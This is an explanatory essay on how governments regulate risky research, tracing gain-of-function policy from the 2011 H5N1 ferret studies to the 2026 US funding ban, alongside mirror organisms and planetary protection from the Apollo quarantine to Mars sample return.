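The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA covered bacteria that might turn out to be dangerous. In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu, a virus already known to be dangerous. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it did not pass from person to person. Both teams produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 might start a human pandemic by changing in a similar way in nature.

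Biologists use "gain of function" for any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such experiments endanger nobody. Governments have tried to regulate only the small share that could make a pathogen more dangerous, but they have struggled to define which experiments those are.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts, what to do about the two unpublished papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the board first recommended removing details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed that recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The board had no legal power over either paper, and the United States had no general policy on creating viruses that could cause pandemics. The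 researchers had already stopped their work in January, when 39 flu specialists agreed to a 60-day pause that they later extended to a year.

### Pandemics that research may already have caused

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957 and came back in 1977, first in China and the Soviet Union and then worldwide. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. A flu virus that had circulated for 27 years would have mutated much more, so virologists generally think the 1977 strain had spent most of that time in a freezer. A laboratory accident or a trial of an insufficiently weakened live vaccine could have released it. The pandemic was mild, mainly because most people over about 25 had already been exposed to the virus.

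The SARS laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004 are better documented. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Taipei, a researcher caught it while cleaning up waste in a high-containment laboratory. Two workers at China's national virology institute in Beijing fell ill in 2004, and the virus spread to seven other people before quarantine stopped the outbreak. One of the seven, the mother of one of the workers, died.

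Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. In June 2025, an expert group that advises the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without records that China had not shared. If a laboratory worker caught a natural virus collected for research, COVID-19 began with the same kind of accident as the SARS laboratory infections but was vastly larger. The catastrophe that the gain-of-function rules address, a pandemic caused by an enhanced virus, has already happened only if researchers had enhanced the virus that causes COVID-19.

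Research of some kind probably started a pandemic in 1977. No pandemic has been shown to come from a virus that researchers had made more dangerous. The fear of such a pandemic still has much firmer support than the fear of recombinant gut bacteria had in 1976, because laboratory escapes and onward spread are both on record. Evidence is missing on how an enhanced virus would behave in people, and nobody can responsibly test that.

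### One set of accident reports, two answers

In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to quantify the risk. They used accident reports that American laboratories had sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. These recorded four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.

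Multiplying 0.002 by 0.05 gives 0.0001, and multiplying 0.002 by 0.6 gives 0.0012. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, which they thought might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The risk grows with the size of the field. At the same rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection and roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani added an ethical argument in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), based on the Nuremberg Code, which governs experiments on people. Under the code, scientists may risk human life only if the benefits are large enough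 and safer methods could not produce them.

Fouchier answered that average figures did not describe his laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he described staff who handled animals in pairs, used sealed cabinets and special masks, and had been vaccinated against the H5N1 strain they studied. With these safeguards, he estimated that an escape would occur less than once in 33 billion years. His annual probability is 3 million to 33 million times smaller than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

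Part of the gap comes from how each side treated the absence of viral infections. Fouchier's critics pointed out in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) that a count of zero, like the clean record on reactor pipes, sets only an upper limit on the rate. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, that limit (three divided by 2,044) would be 0.15 per cent, slightly below the critics' original figure of 0.2 per cent. They also listed infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and noted that laboratories usually underreport such infections.

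The rest of the gap comes mostly from how much protection Fouchier assumed his safeguards gave. Like General Electric's figure for reactor shutdown relays, his probability is so small that it allows almost no chance of common-cause failures, in which one error defeats several safeguards at once. In 2014, for example, American government scientists found that a culture of mild bird flu was contaminated with H5N1. Someone who believes a culture is mild may work without the sealed cabinet, the special mask and the vaccine.

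Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. The four infections involved other pathogens, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may spread poorly between people. Their highest death toll also assumes that a transmissible H5N1 would be as deadly as the known cases suggest, although doctors probably missed some mild cases. Their range could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it is still much more credible than Fouchier's figure because it stays close to observed rates.

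The government commissioned its own risk-benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, and received it in April 2016. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of working with enhanced viruses to those of working with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate absolute risk. The comparison could help a funder see which kinds of enhancement add the most danger, but not whether the true annual risk was closer to one in 10,000 or one in 33 billion, or how much benefit would justify that risk.

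### Funding conditions, 2013 to 2025

The government had begun writing rules before anyone had seriously estimated the odds. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the successor to HEW, set seven criteria for funding experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The department had to approve each project, so the final decision was made above the agency that wanted to fund the work. HHS had funded both disputed ferret studies, so a funding condition could apply even to Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands.

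Epstein considers the first criterion the most important. The virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce, a requirement he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it cannot prepare anyone for a natural outbreak, and a laboratory is the only likely source of the disease.

In 2014 the government's leading laboratories reported a run of accidents. Besides the contaminated flu culture, they had shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead, and had found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. None of the accidents involved enhanced viruses, but they undermined the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes. On 17 October the White House paused funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between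 mammals through the respiratory route. An agency head could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS replaced it with a new review framework. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes, the framework covered enhanced versions of pathogens likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Natural strains did not count as enhanced, however dangerous.

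By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects under this framework. Researchers may have proposed few such experiments, or the definition may have exempted most of them from review, since it covered only those that a reviewer predicted would probably produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Outsiders knew too little about the reviews to tell which. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and to require a senior official to sign off on approvals.

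A May 2024 policy combined these reviews with the wider oversight of research that others could misuse. It required an experiment's benefits to justify the risk of a pandemic, but it left out the No Blue Sky principle. Reviewers could therefore, in theory, have approved the creation of a virus that would never have existed otherwise, if they thought the benefits were large enough.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he also told officials to arrange to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. He wrote that COVID-19 had "revealed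 the risk of such practices", which treats its disputed origin as more or less settled.

The order set a deadline of 120 days for the replacement, which fell on 2 September 2025. Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed the deadline, and that NIH had suspended funding for 40 experiments that July. NIH's own reviewers had judged some of the studies it moved to cancel to be safe, according to Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research*. The new policy came more than ten months late, so a measure meant to last a few months stayed in force for over a year.

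### The policy of July 2026

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date of 20 July, and the White House released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

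- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist useful drugs or other protective measures, or helping it escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an extinct or eradicated agent.

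The list resembles the seven effects in a 2012 federal policy on research that others could misuse. But that policy applied only to 15 named pathogens and toxins, while the new one covers biological agents of every kind, so it has to rely mainly on the condition about societal consequences to exclude ordinary microbiology. Officials' examples of such consequences include a surge of patients that stops the health system from functioning and heavy trade losses in an important farm product.

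A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. The government may fund such work after a review confirms that it does not belong in the prohibited category. The definitions exclude outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

Suppose a virologist wants to check whether a bird flu vaccine still works against recent natural strains. If the plan is to create a dangerous strain that the vaccine cannot stop, the government will not fund it. If the work might produce such a strain as a by-product, and experts think the chance is more than trivial, the project goes to review. If they think it could happen but almost certainly won't, the virologist can proceed without review.

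This threshold is based on how likely the experiment is to produce the dangerous trait, regardless of how bad the result would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a crop disease and the same chance of creating a pandemic virus could both count as highly unlikely, though the second should worry a funder far more. The NRC's proposed frequency thresholds for reactor accidents raise a similar problem. But without some minimum likelihood, almost any experiment on a microbe would need a review, since few biologists can promise that an outcome is impossible.

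A footnote to the definition also qualifies the prohibition. It calls for weighing the possible benefits of research that helps develop medical countermeasures, but does not specify whether a large benefit can take an experiment out of the prohibited category.

Researchers must first assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. Their institution then checks the proposal, and for potential cases it prepares a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. A single national board, the "independent third-party review body", makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. Each year the board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases that researchers declared to be of no concern. Federal funding agencies are to establish the board and its members will include officials, so it will be independent of the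 applicant and of any one agency, but not of the government.

Anyone whose research may have become prohibited must stop it immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. These sanctions are much heavier than those NIH used against Martin Cline in the early 1980s.

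Recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep part of the proceeds. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement material does not automatically make it so, but universities still have reason to check each declaration carefully.

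Critics mainly object that the policy sets severe penalties without clearly defining what it prohibits. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) called the difference between prohibited and potential research ambiguous and said the ban would weaken the country's preparation for outbreaks. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Sara Reardon of *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told her that it seemed designed to discourage infectious disease research in general (extract from Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

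The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy. In *Headwinds and harm* he accuses its opponents of defending gain-of-function research in general when the dispute is only about the dangerous kind. He challenges them to name a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from the dangerous kind. This is a fair challenge to the claims made for the ferret studies, but it doesn't address the complaint that a researcher may be unable to tell in advance whether an experiment is dangerous.

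Agency guidance might settle some of this. Counting from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that work it had already flagged would stay paused until both were in place. No agency seems to have announced either by mid-November. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also took comments until 19 October on a separate draft biosafety policy for all biohazards, which would replace the recombinant DNA Guidelines.

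### Privately funded experiments

Because the 2026 policy works through federal money, the duties it creates depend on who pays.

| Source of money | What the policy requires |
| --- | --- |
| Federal government | No prohibited research; review of potential cases |
| Another funder, at an institution with federal life sciences money | The institution must check for such work and report it every year |
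| Another funder, at an institution without federal life sciences money | Nothing, though it may lose eligibility for future federal money if it does not follow similar procedures |

Most American universities that study pathogens fall into the first two rows. The government "strongly" encourages them, but does not require them, to prevent prohibited work that it does not fund. A company or foundation with its own laboratory falls into the third row. Purely computational work is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

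The US government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that it needs "additional statutory action" to stop all such research. The 2025 executive order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in authority, within 180 days, by 1 November 2025. More than eight months after that deadline, the government promised in the policy only that an interagency group would explore the options. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the matter in the same terms on 17 November.

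Federal law requires anyone, including private laboratories, who possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins to follow the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever funds the work. But the Congressional Research Service found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. In 2024 a group of researchers urged Congress to extend that year's policy to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of funding, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

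The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025 as S. 854, would create a board by statute to review federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. The statute would make the review harder for a later president to abolish, but the review would still be limited to federal funding. Another bill, S. 738, would restrict gain-of-function research. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

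In 2023, Florida passed a statute banning research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens within the state. Like the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, it applies whether or not the researchers have a grant. A state ban can keep dangerous laboratories away from the state's residents, but it cannot protect them from a pandemic that starts in another state.

### Mirror organisms

The 2026 policy also covers mirror organisms, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, but not a living mirror cell.

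In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, could be catastrophic. The immune system recognises and breaks down bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many of its defences might not work on a mirror version. The bacterium could then multiply in people, animals or plants with little resistance. It could also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror cells.

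Other scientists doubt parts of this argument. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, considers a complete mirror organism a very distant prospect and worries that broad restrictions would hold back useful chemistry. Mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body because its enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Another objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The warning had already addressed this objection, noting that some nutrients have no handedness and that certain bacteria can live on them. It is not known whether a mirror bacterium could grow fast enough on such nutrients to cause disease.

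A catastrophe caused by mirror life would have less precedent than one caused by an enhanced virus. Laboratories have leaked viruses, and viruses have caused pandemics. No mirror organism has ever existed, so the case for a ban rests entirely on reasoning from the known chemistry of other organisms.

It is also the clearest possible breach of Epstein's No Blue Sky principle. Evolution has never produced a mirror bacterium in some four billion years, as far as anyone knows, and has no plausible way of turning an ordinary bacterium into its mirror image. Research on a living mirror pathogen would therefore protect people only from one that someone else had created. A ban on creating one would sacrifice little at present, since nobody can do it and chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a living cell. The reactor pipe rule, by contrast, imposed costs on every plant from the start.

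The government put its ban in a footnote that classes the "creation of mirror organisms" as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. The category fits awkwardly, because a mirror bacterium would be a new agent rather than a more harmful version of an existing one, but the footnote leaves no room to argue about whether it applies.

It is harder to say which steps toward a mirror cell the ban covers. A chemist who makes a single mirror protein for a drug is not creating an organism. Cells use ribosomes to build proteins, and making a mirror ribosome would be a much larger step because it could produce the other mirror proteins that a cell needs. A team might build one without intending to make a cell, and reviewers would have to decide whether the work counted as potential gain-of-function research. The exclusion for "highly unlikely" outcomes would not help reviewers much, because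 experts disagree about how close such a team would be to making a mirror cell.

Researchers can test some of the warning's claims without making a living organism, for example by checking whether immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins. A strong response would weaken the case for the ban, but it would not show how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in blood or soil, which researchers can learn directly only by building one.

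## Planetary protection from Apollo to Mars sample return

International law has covered the danger of life from another planet since 1967. Nobody has found such life, so nobody can predict its composition the way chemists can predict a mirror bacterium's.

Space agencies divide planetary protection into forward and back contamination. Forward contamination means carrying Earth life to other worlds, which mainly threatens science. A bacterium from a Florida launch site might grow on Mars, or turn up in a life-detection instrument and be mistaken for Martian life. Back contamination means bringing possible extraterrestrial life to Earth, where it might cause disease or crowd out existing organisms.

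Technicians regularly find live microbes on spacecraft, so the only conjecture in forward contamination is that these microbes could grow on other worlds. In back contamination, the existence of extraterrestrial organisms and the harm they might do on Earth are both conjecture.

The two can also be confused, because a microbe carried from Earth and brought back can look like extraterrestrial life. In November 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts brought home the camera of Surveyor 3, a probe that had stood on the Moon for 31 months. Microbiologists found *Streptococcus mitis*, a bacterium from the human mouth, inside it. Scientific American treats the bacterium as having reached the Moon, but scientists who reviewed the evidence in 2011 thought it more likely that someone had contaminated the camera in the laboratory after its return.

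### From the treaty to the launch licence

The scientific standards are older than the treaty. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), the International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate work on the problem in 1956, a year before the first satellite. An international council of scientific bodies set up the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) in 1958, and COSPAR adopted its first numerical limits in 1964.

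Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty made the general aim binding on states. *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (National Academies, 2017) prints it in full. States must explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" caused by extraterrestrial matter. They must adopt appropriate measures "where necessary". The treaty does not define harmful contamination, set a numerical limit or create an inspectorate.

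A state that expects "potentially harmful interference" from another state's experiment may request consultations. The literal wording covers only interference with activities in outer space, so a government worried about an epidemic from Martian soil would have to argue that an epidemic also interferes with space exploration.

The National Academies found no serious dispute about these provisions in fifty years, and credited the habit of following COSPAR policy. They also listed simpler explanations. Few countries had flown missions that raised the issue, the United States had dominated the field, and no private company had gone to Mars. The wording of the treaty may therefore have done little to prevent disputes.

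COSPAR publishes a detailed policy on how to comply, and calls the current version a "non-legally binding standard" (COSPAR 2026). All spacefaring states have said they will follow it. NASA also requires foreign agencies to follow it when they use NASA equipment, which can make it a contractual obligation for them. COSPAR has limited independence from NASA, because until at least 2018 nearly all of its substantive guidelines began as American policy.

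NASA makes the policy binding through its directives. The main one for robotic missions, NPR 8715.24, dates from 2021, and NASA issued interim directives on the Moon and on crewed flights to Mars in 2020. The directives bind NASA staff, and they bind contractors and partners through their agreements with the agency. They don't apply to a company that flies without NASA's help.

Article VI of the treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise the space activities of such companies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and can refuse a payload that would breach the country's international obligations. But the FAA's authority covers only launch and re-entry, and in 2018 the National Academies pointed to a "regulatory gap" over what private spacecraft do in between. An executive order of August 2025 required the Commerce Department to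 propose a way of authorising novel missions.

### One chance in a thousand

COSPAR first tried to control forward contamination by setting probability limits. In 1964 it allowed a lander at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single live organism. In 1969 it instead limited the chance of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 during the planet's "period of biological exploration", the years set aside for finding out whether it has native life.

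Planners divided this allowance like a budget. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 chances in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2. Each country then shared its portion among its missions. An engineer could check a mission against its share with a formula of this kind:

*P* ≈ *N* × *s* × *r* × *g*

*N* is the number of live microbes aboard at launch, *s* is the chance that a microbe survives the flight and landing, *r* is the chance that it gets out of the spacecraft into the surroundings, and *g* is the chance that it then grows.

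Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a lander carries 300,000 microbes, one in ten survives, one in 100 of the survivors gets out, and one in 10,000 of those grows. The result is 0.03, thirty times the allowance for the whole planet. If engineers first bake the lander so that only one microbe in 10,000 stays alive, the result falls to three in a million, a reasonable share for a single mission.

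If *g* is instead one in ten billion, the unbaked lander has a contamination risk of three in 100 million, and baking it is a waste of money. The decision therefore depends on *g*, the factor that scientists knew least about. They could count microbes on a spacecraft and expose samples to vacuum and radiation, but they had to estimate *r* from imagined crashes and *g* for a planet whose soil nobody had touched.

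In 1978, after two Viking landers had examined that soil, an American scientific panel put *g* below one in ten billion for most of the Martian surface and below one in ten million at the polar caps. COSPAR traces its present limits for Mars to a 1 in 10,000 probability of suitable growth conditions. That probability is up to a million times higher than the panel's upper bounds, though the figures do not measure quite the same thing.

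Multiplying also treats the microbes' chances of growing as independent, although soil that suits one probably suits many. For reactor shutdown relays, this kind of mistake made the risk look far too small. Here the error is on the safe side, because the formula gives the expected number of microbes that grow, which can't be lower than the chance that at least one does.

NASA reviewed the method in 1982, partly because the factors were so uncertain, and proposed sorting missions by destination and type. COSPAR adopted the change in 1984. The current categories are roughly these:

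| Category | Missions | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Io | Brief documentation |
| II | Missions to the Moon, Venus, comets and most asteroids | Documentation, sometimes a list of organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters at Mars or an icy moon such as Europa | Clean assembly and a low chance of accidental impact |
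| IV | Landers on those same worlds | Limits on live microbes as well |
| V | Any mission that brings material back | Containment, unless scientists agree that the source has no life |

An ordinary Mars lander may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores, the tough dormant form of some bacteria. At most 300,000 of these may be on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. If the lander will look for living organisms, the surface limit is 30 spores, either for the whole lander or for the parts that handle samples.

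These are measurable acceptance criteria, like the temperature limit for reactor cladding. Technicians collect microbes from the hardware, heat them to 80 °C for 15 minutes, and count what grows in a standard dish over three days. A project manager can't dispute the count, but the method finds only organisms that grow in that dish, so a lander can pass while carrying many others.

COSPAR still uses the old probability limits where it has no better rule. The default limit is still 1 in 1,000, and the limit for icy worlds is 1 in 10,000 over a thousand years. The 2026 version of its policy changed the definition of a vulnerable place on those worlds from one with liquid water to one warmer than −28 °C, because no known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. If someone finds an organism that can, COSPAR will have a clear reason to tighten the rule.

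NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) describes a wider move from prescriptive rules to objectives and "assurance" cases, in which a mission team argues from evidence that it has met the objective. The NRC's optional Part 53 gives reactor developers a similar freedom, and both approaches need reviewers who are competent to reject a bad argument.

### The Apollo quarantine

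Apollo is the only program in which NASA has enforced back contamination rules on people returning from another world. In July 1964, officials and scientists from NASA, the Public Health Service, the army and other bodies met for two days to discuss microbes from the Moon. They knew measles and smallpox had killed millions of people without immunity. They also feared that an organism barely surviving on the Moon would flourish in Earth's mild conditions.

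Participants decided to plan as though any organism able to infect Earth would do so. The Atomic Energy Commission later took the same approach in its pipe-break rule.

The Public Health Service had leverage over NASA. In 1965 the director of its Communicable Disease Center warned that the service would not let astronauts back into the country without a quarantine facility. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination followed in January 1966, with members from NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and the departments responsible for health, agriculture and the interior. According to a National Academies chronology, the quarantine raised the expected cost of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston from $6.5 million to $9.1 million. A House subcommittee turned down the first funding request, and Congress did not release the money until August 1966.

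NASA did not publish its quarantine regulation, *Extraterrestrial Exposure* (1969), in the Federal Register until 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off. The regulation, which became 14 CFR Part 1211, let NASA's administrator quarantine any person, animal or object that was "extraterrestrially exposed". The term covered anyone or anything that had touched another celestial body or entered its atmosphere, and anyone or anything that had later been close to such a person, animal or object. A violator faced a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both.

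NASA cited its founding statute, a criminal law protecting its facilities, and Article IX as authority for the regulation. It did not cite section 361, the public health power that officials later declined to use against recombinant DNA. NASA's staff could not release a quarantined person without the administrator's agreement, even under a court order. The regulation gave NASA strong powers over other people but set no standard for how well NASA's own containment had to work.

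The astronauts were to be isolated for 21 days from their departure from the Moon. Planners based that figure on diseases on Earth, the only ones they had experience with. An infection that took longer to show symptoms would have gone unnoticed until after the isolation ended.

Under the original plan, the capsule would stay sealed until a crane lifted it onto an aircraft carrier. NASA officials then decided that a sealed capsule might suffocate the crew, or drown them if it sank. So the capsule vented to the air on the way down, and the astronauts opened the hatch at sea and climbed out in isolation suits. The suits later had seawater inside, so they probably leaked.

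Some committee members objected to the change. Wolf Vishniac, a microbiologist representing the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that Apollo "is moving at a pace which we cannot stop". President Kennedy had set a deadline of the end of 1969 for a landing, and an advisory committee had little power against that deadline.

The laboratory was in poor condition too. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in December 1968, and containment failed in every part of the building during a rehearsal the following March. After the Moon rocks arrived, a photographic technician picked up a film magazine and found black dust on his hand. Gloves on the sealed cabinets split. On 6 August a leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By then 19 people, including the astronauts, were in quarantine. Doctors could break the quarantine in a medical emergency, so an astronaut made seriously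 ill by a lunar microbe would have gone to an ordinary hospital.

Half a century later, the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot concluded in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023) that the breaches would probably have exposed Earth to lunar microbes if there had been any. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes him as saying that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, NASA officials knew that the protocol probably would not work.

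The splashdown alone supports Degroot's conclusion, since anything that came out of the capsule reached the Pacific before the laboratory could contain it. The laboratory accidents are weaker evidence because exposed workers went into quarantine with the crew, where doctors might still have detected a disease that spread only between people.

NASA had a defensible reason for venting the capsule, since suffocation was a known danger to the three astronauts and most scientists thought lunar life very unlikely. The agency's public assurances are harder to defend, because it called its preparations exhaustive while its own inspectors were recording the failures.

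The crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14 went through the same quarantine. Laboratory staff exposed bacteria, plants and animals to lunar dust and found no sign of an infectious organism, though some plants grew faster. NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971 because it had samples from three landing sites and good evidence that the Moon was dry and lifeless. The rules for K-12 took longer to relax. The quarantine regulation stayed in the printed code until 1991.

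The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) found that poor motivation among the staff had contributed to the breaches of the Apollo quarantine. Few of the geologists had believed in the danger, and many resented rules that kept them from the rocks.

### One particle in a million

Mars once had lakes and rivers and may still have habitable places underground, so evidence from the Moon does not settle the question for Mars. COSPAR therefore puts Mars samples under "restricted Earth return". The capsule must not break on landing. Everything that touched Mars has to be sterilised or sealed, which engineers call breaking the chain of contact. Scientists may distribute unsterilised material only after testing it for life and biological hazards. If the seal seems to have failed during the flight and sterilisation is impossible, controllers should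 abandon the sample in space.

COSPAR sets no numerical limit on the chance of an escape. The best-known proposal, made by a European Science Foundation panel in 2012, is that the chance of even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger escaping should be less than one in a million.

Planners had earlier used a particle size of 0.2 micrometres, close to the smallest free-living cell that biologists then thought possible. By 2012 biologists knew of smaller cells, and of virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes, so the panel reduced the size twentyfold, to 0.01 micrometres. It said that releasing anything larger than 0.05 micrometres would be unacceptable. The panel kept the one-in-a-million figure that planners were already using, and did not derive it from any fact about Mars. It judged the figure adequate in light of the risks that society accepts elsewhere.

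The one-in-a-million target also applies to the probability of a release, which is the only factor engineers control. A release would cause a disaster only if the particle contained something alive that could survive on Earth and do damage, and nobody can estimate those chances.

A design team can't show by testing that the failure rate is below one in a million, because that would take about three million landings without a failure, even at 95 per cent confidence. The team has to combine the failure rates of seals, heat shields and navigation systems, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, and its estimate can likewise miss a single cause that makes several of them fail together.

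In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles from the solar wind and needed no quarantine, hit the Utah desert at about 300 kilometres an hour and broke open. Its parachute never opened because engineers had designed the deceleration sensors, including the spares, to be installed upside down. Designers of the American and European capsule for Mars samples left out the parachute and planned a shell that could survive hitting the ground.

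That capsule may never fly. NASA's Perseverance rover has filled 33 sample tubes, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*, but the estimated cost of fetching them reached $11 billion before planners cut it to about $7 billion. *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project* describes how Congress withdrew support from the existing programme in January 2026. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that a new NASA team will start work in January 2027 and recommend an approach by the end of that year.

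China will probably bring back the first Mars samples. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and return around 2031, according to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026). A laboratory in Hefei will open and sterilise the samples and assess their biological risk. An official of the organisation that will help run it said China would follow COSPAR's policy. Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026) calls the building the world's first planetary protection laboratory, though the Lunar Receiving Laboratory was arguably the first.

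Article IX binds China, but COSPAR has no power to inspect the laboratory or enforce the pledge, and NASA's directives don't apply there. If Tianwen-3 succeeds, people everywhere will depend on containment that Chinese officials have approved.

### The tardigrades on Beresheet

On 11 April 2019 Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL and Israel Aerospace Industries, crashed on the Moon. It carried an archive of human knowledge from an American organisation, the Arch Mission Foundation. That summer the foundation's founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained several thousand dried tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive years without water. He said he had not told SpaceIL about them.

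The tardigrades almost certainly did no harm. They can't revive without water, and they probably didn't survive the crash. In 2021 British researchers fired frozen tardigrades at sand and found that none survived impacts faster than about 900 metres a second. The researchers thought the Beresheet crash had produced a greater shock than those impacts did at that speed.

Beresheet had launched from Florida on a SpaceX rocket under an FAA licence. The FAA reviewed the payload, but such reviews depend on what applicants declare. Israel and the United States both had some duty of supervision under Article VI, but neither government knew there were animals aboard. The same omission on a flight to Mars could have spoiled a search for life.

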